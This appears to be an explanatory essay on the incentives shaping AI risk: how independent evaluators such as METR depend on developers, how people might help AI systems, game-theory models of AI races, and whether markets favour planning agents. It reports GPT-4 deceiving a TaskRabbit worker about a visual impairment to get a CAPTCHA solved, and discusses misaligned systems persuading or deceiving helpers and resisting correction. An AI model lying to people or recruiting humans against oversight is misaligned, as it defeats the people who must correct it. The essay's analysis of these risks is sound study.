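Workers have more choice when they can refuse together. Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI in scripts, though their contract largely didn't settle whether companies could train AI on their work. Data contractors would find this much harder. They live in many countries and often don't know one another, and the data company can hide the customer's name behind a code name. Some have already lost work in their own field, so the pay is worth more to them.

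A contractor who grades chemistry answers usually doesn't know which model the grades will help train or what else that model will be able to do. A chemist with strong views about AI risk might therefore help a developer she would refuse to join.

### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

An outside evaluator can't test a secret model or inspect a company's safeguards unless the developer lets it in. METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies, but it needs access to their models and information. Its terms with Anthropic changed considerably in autumn 2026.

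| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Test scores and answers from Anthropic, an interview, and ten business days with the model | Review and edit it |
| October review of misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part or veto publication |
| November assessment of AI's effect on research speed | A private risk report and extensive other unpublished data | Redact information that wasn't public |

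For its September evaluation, METR (2026) worked unpaid and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It ran only a few tests of its own. METR wrote the first draft of the summary and approved the final text after Anthropic edited it. An evaluator in this position can notice when a company's evidence doesn't support its claims, but has more trouble discovering evidence the company left out.

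The October review was harsher than one might expect under a veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and private examples made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says the company's feedback did not change any conclusion.

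This is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer and still criticise it. An earlier example is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found in effect that Anthropic had not justified its claim that the risk in February was very low. But a veto also affects which reviews the public can read. If a company blocked one damning review and allowed nine mild ones, outsiders would see nine honest reports and get the wrong impression. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, though the October terms would have allowed it.

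On October 15 Anthropic gave METR access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators would work inside the company and that Anthropic could no longer veto their conclusions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators are there partly because the company can't publish everything that bears on safety. They can see the private evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

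Greater access produced a new difficulty within three weeks, because the more an evaluator learns in confidence, the more the public has to rely on its judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason, since publishing a better way to train models would hardly help safety. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But readers can't check the reasoning behind those conclusions, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

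METR also used its new access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The most detailed attack on METR's independence came before the new arrangement began. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, which would cost a lot to buy. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges also doubts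 that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands, and notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

These facts support a worry about bias, but Gyges goes further and suggests that Anthropic is trying to sabotage real oversight. METR's published criticisms count against the idea that it simply says what Anthropic wants, but it still has an incentive to be a little kinder, for example when deciding whether to call a risk "low" or "uncertain". The people most capable of evaluating frontier models tend to have friends at the companies that build them, so a stricter rule on social ties would exclude some of the best evaluators.

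Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. It also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt Claude. A developer can replace an evaluator that becomes too difficult, which gives evaluators a reason to be agreeable. Evaluators can weaken that incentive by working with several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so losing one developer would not have ended the project. All four took part voluntarily, though, and the developer with the most to hide has the strongest reason to decline to take part.

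### People who help an AI system itself

Employees and evaluators deal with a developer, but a person can also help an AI system directly. The system may pay, deceive or persuade them, or they may already share its goals. Their reason for helping matters because someone who works for pay may stop when the payments end, and someone who was deceived may stop on learning the truth.

Paid human help for AI systems is already ordinary. In a 2025 experiment that Anthropic ran with the company Andon Labs, a Claude model managed a small office shop and asked people at Andon Labs to restock the shelves. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands. Tens of thousands of people soon offered their services, far exceeding the number of agents looking for help. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, tried it for two days and earned nothing. Several of the jobs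 he found were promotions for AI start-ups, so a person was behind them.

Those cases show that many people don't mind taking instructions from software if they are paid. They give little evidence of whether the same people would take part in something that looked criminal or dangerous. A system would also need its own money, or control over someone else's, to pay them.

The best-known case of deception comes from a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI published in March 2023. Researchers from the group that later became METR wanted to know whether the model could get help with a task it couldn't do. The model, with the researchers acting for it online, asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The model falsely claimed to have a visual impairment, and he helped. Although the favour was small and the conditions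 were artificial, the worker suspected the truth and still accepted a single false excuse.

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Without being paid to help it, he found a lawyer to represent it and published his conversations with it. Google fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. LaMDA was far weaker than current models, and Lemoine was an experienced engineer who knew he was talking to an AI model. Google could respond quickly because he acted openly.

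An AI system can also persuade people without planning to. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This distressed many users, who liked the model's warmth or thought of it as a friend. They campaigned under the slogan "keep4o", and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite more protests and a petition with about 20,000 signatures. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, but that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

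The campaign kept GPT-4o available for another six months. Nobody has shown that the model tried to recruit defenders, and its users had sensible reasons to object when OpenAI abruptly withdrew a product they paid for. But lawsuits against OpenAI allege that the warm, agreeable manner those users liked contributed to suicides and delusions, so affection for a model is a poor guide to whether it is safe to keep. A September 2025 LessWrong post by Adele Lopez collected examples of users who had built websites and online communities on behalf of a chatbot character, many after long conversations with GPT-4o.

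Some people would welcome AI successors without an AI persuading them. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by trial and reward), argued that AI will eventually take over from humanity and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. Elon Musk says that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Sutton and Page are influential, and their view isn't confused, since a parent can also be glad that the next generation will run things.

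Holding that view is very different from helping a particular AI system take power. Someone who hopes for wise and happy successors has a strong reason to oppose a system that is neither, and Sutton's picture of succession doesn't require anyone to be killed. A misaligned system would have to convince such people that it was the successor they hoped for, so it would probably have to deceive them to get their help.

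Others might help an AI system early because they expect it to win and hope it will reward them. But once the system no longer needs its helpers, it gains nothing by rewarding them unless it cares about keeping promises or needs a reputation for doing so. A helper who trusts it to keep its promises is assuming that it is at least partly aligned.

None of these cases involved a person knowingly helping an AI system do serious harm. Whether a system could find such a person depends on how many people could do the task and whether it needs particular ones. If any one of 10,000 people could do a task, and one person in a thousand would agree to it, the chance that at least one of them would agree is over 99.99%. But if the task requires five particular people, and each would agree with a probability of 1%, the chance that all five would agree is one in ten billion. It is therefore much easier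 to find someone for a task that many people can do than to win over a specific group of officials or engineers.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but often they don't. A false story that convinces one engineer may convince the others. The more likely case is that a misaligned system makes money for its developer and so already has thousands of helpers, who don't conspire and think they are just doing their jobs. If two people each had a 1% chance of agreeing to a dangerous step, requiring both to approve it would cut the chance to one in 10,000, provided they judged independently. It would help much less if both held shares that would lose value when they refused.

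## Competition between companies and between governments

Competition becomes a race when being first brings a reward that latecomers miss, so each side gains by moving faster than it otherwise would. Drug companies race, for example, when only the first to file can get the patent. Two bakeries on the same street compete for customers without racing, because neither gains much by opening a month before the other, and both can stay in business for decades.

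AI developers compete for customers, who can switch to a rival's model at short notice. They are also in a race if the first developer to reach some level of capability gets a lead that nobody can close, perhaps because its AI then improves itself too quickly for the others to catch up. Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible, but believing that it is gives a developer a reason to race.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Competitive dynamics tied for the most severe. On average, the experts put its chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so we can infer little about extinction from this figure.

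### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to build whether or not the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that this description is accurate only when the danger is fairly small.

Suppose the winner of the race gains W and the loser loses W. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI, and each side loses d. If both build, they are equally likely to win, so the gain and loss of W average to zero.

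| Payoff to one side | Other side pauses | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qd |
| It builds | (1 − q)W − qd | −qd |

If the other side builds, building is always better, by (1 − q)W, where q is the chance that building leads to a loss of control and W is the value of winning. If the other side pauses, building is better only when q is below W/(W + d), where d is the harm from losing control. For someone who thinks that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that limit is 10%. Below the limit, building is better whatever the other side does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which both sides will pause if they trust each other and build if they don't.

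The essay points out that Amodei and Musk have both given estimates of 10% or more, at which a mutual pause could hold without enforcement, depending on how much they value winning. One reader replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning much more than national interest alone would explain.

Fear of losing doesn't change the 10% limit, but it does raise how confident a side must be that the other will pause before it should pause too. With W = 1, d = 9 and q = 20%, a side should pause if it thinks the other is more than 44% likely to pause. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold would rise to 62%.

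### A race that rewards carelessness

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams try to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

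A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has just made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

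s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the top two affect the outcome. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e), which is at least as high if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to overtake.

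These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The model assumes that a winner with no precautions causes a disaster, so its percentages are useful for showing how the risk changes, not as forecasts. A larger μ lowers the risk because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Extra teams usually raise it, because a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by being careless. An exception occurs when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because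 it is unlikely that all five are weak.

Enmity is the easiest of these factors to change, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through joint projects, mergers and shared discoveries. Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. If a rival's success is only a hundredth as bad for a team as a disaster, e is 0.01, and five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take full precautions even when μ is as low as 0.05. OpenAI's founders, who feared that Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship, would have had a much higher e.

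### How much does racing speed things up?

In more recent models, developers choose how fast to go. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of those resources into speed. Past a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

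In this model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk when there are few firms, because they spend enough of the money on safety, but it raises the risk when there are many. Companies in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each of them slow down without falling behind.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how racing between labs affects the chance of catastrophe in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In its model, three racing labs cross this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the share of computing power that each lab could put into capability research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.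 The rule is chosen to be best for the labs and does not take into account what anyone else could lose.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both are assumptions, and the size of the gap is the result. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each lab bearing only part of the danger its speed creates. If the racing risk is 25% instead, the contest's share falls to 44%.

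In this model, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Safety work can't make up for speed either. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety while still racing would lower the risk only from 75% to 54%.

### When the shared danger cancels out

Developers in these models can lower the risk by being careful. Tan considers a harsher case, in which somebody will deploy a dangerous AI and the only question is who. The argument first appeared in December 2025 and can be illustrated with two developers.

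Suppose developer B will deploy if developer A doesn't. The AI is worth $100 billion to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other developer. Deployment costs $10 billion. There is a 90% chance that the AI is safe. If it isn't, each developer loses $1,000 billion.

| A's expected result, in billions of dollars | A deploys first | A waits and B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 90 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | −100 | −100 |
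| Cost of deployment | −10 | 0 |
| Total | −20 | −100 |

A expects to lose $20 billion by deploying, and does it anyway because waiting is $80 billion worse. Now make the catastrophe ten times as bad. The totals become −920 and −1,000, and the difference is still 80. If V is the prize, I the cost, D the loss from a catastrophe and π the chance that the AI is safe, then

deploying: πV − (1 − π)D − I
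waiting: −(1 − π)D
difference: πV − I

D appears in both of A's options, so it doesn't affect which one A prefers. A has reason to deploy first if the prize is above I/π, or about $11 billion, but it can expect to come out ahead only if the prize is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or about $122 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the upper limit would rise to $1,122 billion and the lower one would stay at $11 billion.

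All of this depends on the assumption that B will deploy regardless of what A does, which is again the case of complete replaceability (r = 1). If B would wait when A did, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −100, and A should wait. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way.

The danger also no longer cancels out of A's decision if a second deployment adds to it. Suppose B deploys regardless and A is deciding whether to. Each system has an independent 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, and if neither does, A and B are equally likely to get the prize. Joining raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. A's expected result is then 0.81 × 50 − 190 − 10, or about −$160 billion, compared with −$100 billion if it stays out. A should join only if the catastrophe would cost it less than about $339 billion.

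A's decision also depends on whether B is safer. Suppose B is slower because it tests more, and its AI is 95% safe. If a catastrophe costs $1,000 billion, letting B go first costs A only $50 billion in expected losses, but A still does better by deploying. If a catastrophe costs $10,000 billion, A's expected loss is $920 billion if it deploys and $500 billion if it waits, so it should let B win.

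Developers tend to believe that they are safer than their competitors. If developer A thinks developer B's AI is only 85% safe, A's fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If B thinks the same about A's AI, both will race harder the worse they expect a catastrophe to be.

### When danger slows a race down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a much more hopeful result, even though the two firms in their model care only about profit. The firms choose their speed from moment to moment, and can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm goes beyond what that research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

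Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, and restraint is the only one when the risk is high. At intermediate levels, either can be stable. Fear of disaster can restrain firms here because a firm's own speed changes the danger and no single deployment ends the competition. If racing added five percentage points a year to both firms' profit growth, compared with keeping pace with safety research, but also carried a constant 8% yearly risk of disaster, the two firms would be better off holding back together. Each would still be tempted to pull ahead alone, because it could then take profits from its rival as well.

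That temptation grows if firms can hide their best models. A firm whose progress stays secret for months can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so Fudenberg and Koh favour openness about what companies have developed internally. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their analysis choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. Companies that release several models a year can do so many times. The end of a race may be closer to what Armstrong and colleagues describe. Tan expects monitoring to calm developers while everyone is far from the goal, but thinks that a developer that is behind might rush out an unsafe system if it learns that its rival is about to finish.

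### What 338 players did

People may not behave the way these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to run competing companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

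The winner, but not the loser, could still lose everything to a setback. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced the full risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round on. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

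They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the other player had just chosen it. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. In one version of the full analysis, players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just played Safe, but a result that strong would turn up by chance nearly one time in twenty (p = 0.048). In another version, the effect wasn't statistically significant. In the simpler versions, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything.

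Some of the unsafe play was good strategy. In a nine-round game in the 90% group against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe just once wins the race, at a 10% risk of a setback, and raises expected earnings to about 99 points.

In this laboratory game, ordinary people with no special liking for risk often took risks in a race and responded to a rival who did. That shows the mechanism is possible, but not how strongly a company would respond, since a company has lawyers, a reputation and billions of dollars at stake. The game also left out the central problem with AI, because a setback hurt only the player who caused it. Every pair was in a race, so there was no comparison group without one to show how much of the risk-taking the race caused.

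### Governments as funders, customers and rivals

Governments can also race each other, and they have motives that companies lack, especially military strength. They also help pay for AI. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in incentives for building chip factories, and in August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Foreign states invest directly in AI developers. An Abu Dhabi fund owns part of OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic.

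Governments influence AI companies far more through what they permit than through what they buy. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which Anthropic now earns in about a day. For example, after Anthropic refused some military uses of its models, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them.

A government has mixed incentives when it regulates AI companies while also owning shares in them, taxing them and arming itself with their products. It loses money and perhaps military strength if its regulators delay a model. Companies know this, and OpenAI has argued that limits on its use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China.

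A government counts more of the harm than a company's owners do. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so a president who cared only about Americans would still count one in 25 of the lives at risk. In Tan's example that wouldn't help, since the danger cancels out however large it is. But governments can also change what a rival does, through inspections, sanctions, threats and negotiated slowdowns, and then the danger no longer cancels out. They could even enter the race to calm it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a cautious public AI project can lead private firms to be more careful too.

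### The case for an American race

Many American officials want their country to get to AGI first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, and in July 2025 the government titled its AI plan "Winning the Race".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case before attacking it. It has four assumptions:

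1. Somebody can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country.
3. A country's safety and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Another country is racing already, or soon will be.

If all four are true, a country that holds back could fall permanently under the control of an authoritarian rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced officials in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also argued that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to be careful. Supporters of a race add that it would bring the benefits of AGI sooner, and that safety researchers need powerful models to study.

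### The reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the two views by scoring the possible outcomes. The scores are only meant to rank them.

| Outcome for the United States | The case for racing | After the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Only the US races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 |

They lower the score for a two-sided race because they think people underestimate its dangers. Solving misalignment would remove only one of those dangers. A government could still use an obedient AGI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war to prevent that, and people could gradually hand control to machines because everyone else was doing so. A race also leaves less time for safety research and for laws and treaties that might help, which take years.

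The score for racing alone falls because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. A country might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's, and rivals can catch up by copying a model's outputs or stealing the model itself. AI companies' security is generally rated two or three on a scale of one to five, where five would stop the best-equipped states. If that is right, a faster American programme would also speed up the Chinese one. Theft would also undermine Aschenbrenner's plan, since a country can't use its lead to work on safety once a rival has stolen the model that gave it that lead.

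With the new scores, the United States gains nothing by racing if China holds back, because the two options tie. If China races, racing is still better for the United States, by 1 to 0. Scoring a one-sided lead slightly higher, at 3.1, would therefore make the situation a prisoner's dilemma again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely, so their case depends mostly on how China would respond.

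A race could also lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes and missiles, so two countries could each believe they were stronger and both choose to fight. If one feared that the other's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and missile launchers, it might strike before then. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures, but the fear could start a war even if it were mistaken.

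Some strategists hope to use that fear. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that got close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks first and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain some time but doubt that it would last, because better algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary and leave fewer targets. If data centres became too secure to hack, missiles would be the only threat left.

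### Is China racing?

The evidence on China's aims is mixed. In 2017 its government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. DeepSeek's founder says he wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive talks about superintelligence. But the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through the economy, with a target of 70% adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found in 2025 that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment showed a race to AGI. In autumn 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not "appear bent on racing to superintelligence". A secret project wouldn't appear in that kind of evidence, though the chips and electricity for a very large one would be hard to hide.

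China's capacity is easier to judge. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. Chinese companies can evidently follow closely, but taking the lead would be harder because they have less money and fewer chips. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years, about a quarter of what Amazon planned to invest in 2026 alone. American export controls limit the supply of chips to Chinese companies, despite smuggling, and affect how quickly they can release new models.

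A country that is behind will probably try to catch up whatever its long-term aims are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even when both firms are willing to hold back, the one that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, and only the leader pauses. China's efforts to close the gap are therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to slow down once it had caught up. America's behaviour while it leads gives China stronger evidence of whether America would slow down.

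## Which kinds of AI the incentives favour

A race affects how fast developers go, but customers, investors and training methods also affect what they build. Two companies could spend the same amount and improve their systems equally fast, while one worked on predicting protein shapes and the other on an agent that could run a business. If both systems were misaligned, the business agent could do far more harm.

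### Systems that plan and understand power

Four years before he announced his move to Anthropic, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises. One is that people will have strong incentives to build systems with all of these properties:

- advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion
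- agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans to reach a goal, using a model of the world
- strategic awareness, which means understanding what would follow from gaining power over people, or from stopping them from switching the system off

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans but models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A system with all three properties could infer that money, computing power and freedom from interference would help it reach almost any goal. If its goal differed from what its designers intended, it would have a reason to stop them from correcting it.

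Carlsmith expects these incentives mainly because such systems would be useful. Selling a product or running an experiment involves working out where different actions would lead and choosing between them. A system that can't do this, or doesn't understand the people and institutions around it, can't do much of the work that people want done.

Systems that plan may also be the easiest to develop. Most jobs don't generate enough data to train a separate system, so it could be cheaper to train one general planner and adapt it to each job. Planning might even appear when nobody wants it, for example in a model that developers train only to predict text. Carlsmith counts these as incentives too, just as a carpenter has an incentive to make flammable tables if the cheapest wood is flammable, even if no buyer wants them.

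He also gives reasons for doubt. Translation doesn't seem to need much planning, specialised systems may need less than general ones, and the danger might deter developers. People have often wrongly predicted that machines would need human abilities to do human tasks.

Carlsmith gave this premise an 80% chance of being true if such systems become possible by 2070. He put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and certainty about this one would raise that only to about 6%. Most of his doubt was about other premises, such as whether aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. The commercial success of AI agents is therefore good evidence for this premise but weak evidence that a catastrophe will follow. He has since raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, a larger increase than certainty about this premise alone could explain.

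### Drexler's alternative

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that anyone needs a powerful general agent. Customers want specific tasks done, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a large collection of AI services with limited tasks could do all of this, including developing new services. Engineers could test each part separately and use rival systems to check one another's work. He thinks building all these abilities into one self-modifying agent would be harder and riskier, and would offer "no compelling value". He restated the idea in January 2026 in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which describes intelligence as a resource that people can steer through structured workflows.

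Carlsmith replies that a collection of limited services can together act as a planner. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's job. One system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on profits, a third predicts whether human judges would call them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. No single system has the goal of running the company, but together they run it. Having people check the plans' legality and ethics would be safer but slower, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to automate that check too.

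Drexler and Carlsmith disagree less than they seem to. Drexler argues mainly against self-improving agents with unlimited goals, while Carlsmith's definition includes systems that plan only while doing a job. Drexler also accepts that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and he expects someone to build general agents unless others prevent it.

By 2026 companies were paying for agents on a large scale. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI comes largely from its early focus on business customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The investment site InterCapital lists software engineering as the largest use of Claude. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that programmers are beginning to give authority to agents that can pursue complex goals on their own. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the delivery company DoorDash gives what its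 technology chief calls "lower-level work" to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

These sales support Carlsmith's view that planning is useful. He also seems to have been right about how developers would build these systems, because they now train one general model and adapt it to coding, law and customer service. That model learns from vast amounts of internet text, including plenty about computing power, AI companies and how people shut systems down.

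Drexler was closer to right about what customers ask for. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him in the newsletter Import AI (2026) with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as one independent agent. Most customers pay for a finished job, and few have any use for software that keeps pursuing its own goals afterwards.

Customers who only want money are an important exception. An investor could tell an agent to increase a fund's value indefinitely by any legal means, and might gain by giving it more freedom than a rival's agent had. Drexler says that agents with such open-ended goals "present particularly difficult problems".

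Bengio and his co-authors would prefer developers to avoid powerful agents altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that the danger requires a combination of intelligence, the means to act and the pursuit of goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions without trying to achieve anything in the world. It might sell well as a research tool or as a check on other systems. But customers who wanted the work done would have to do it themselves or buy an agent from someone else, so a company that sold only answers would give up a large part of the market.

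### Replacing paid workers

*Incentives and Selection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises many arguments about AI risk for showing only that a system could have some dangerous trait. It argues that they should also give evidence that the trait would be profitable, or that training would favour it. It is easy to see why systems that work without people would be profitable.

In August 2026, journalists reported that Anthropic would tell investors its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. Anthropic based this figure on the value of work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Fortune (2026) that if Claude does a job from end to end, its market is essentially what employers pay for that work. The world's workers earn roughly $60 trillion a year in total, so the estimate makes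 sense only if AI can do a very large share of their jobs.

The $30 trillion figure is a poor forecast of revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, or 0.2% of that. Brunicki warned that cheaper systems built on open models could take much of the market. Companies also tend to make such estimates as large as they can; Uber, for example, once put its own market at $6 trillion.

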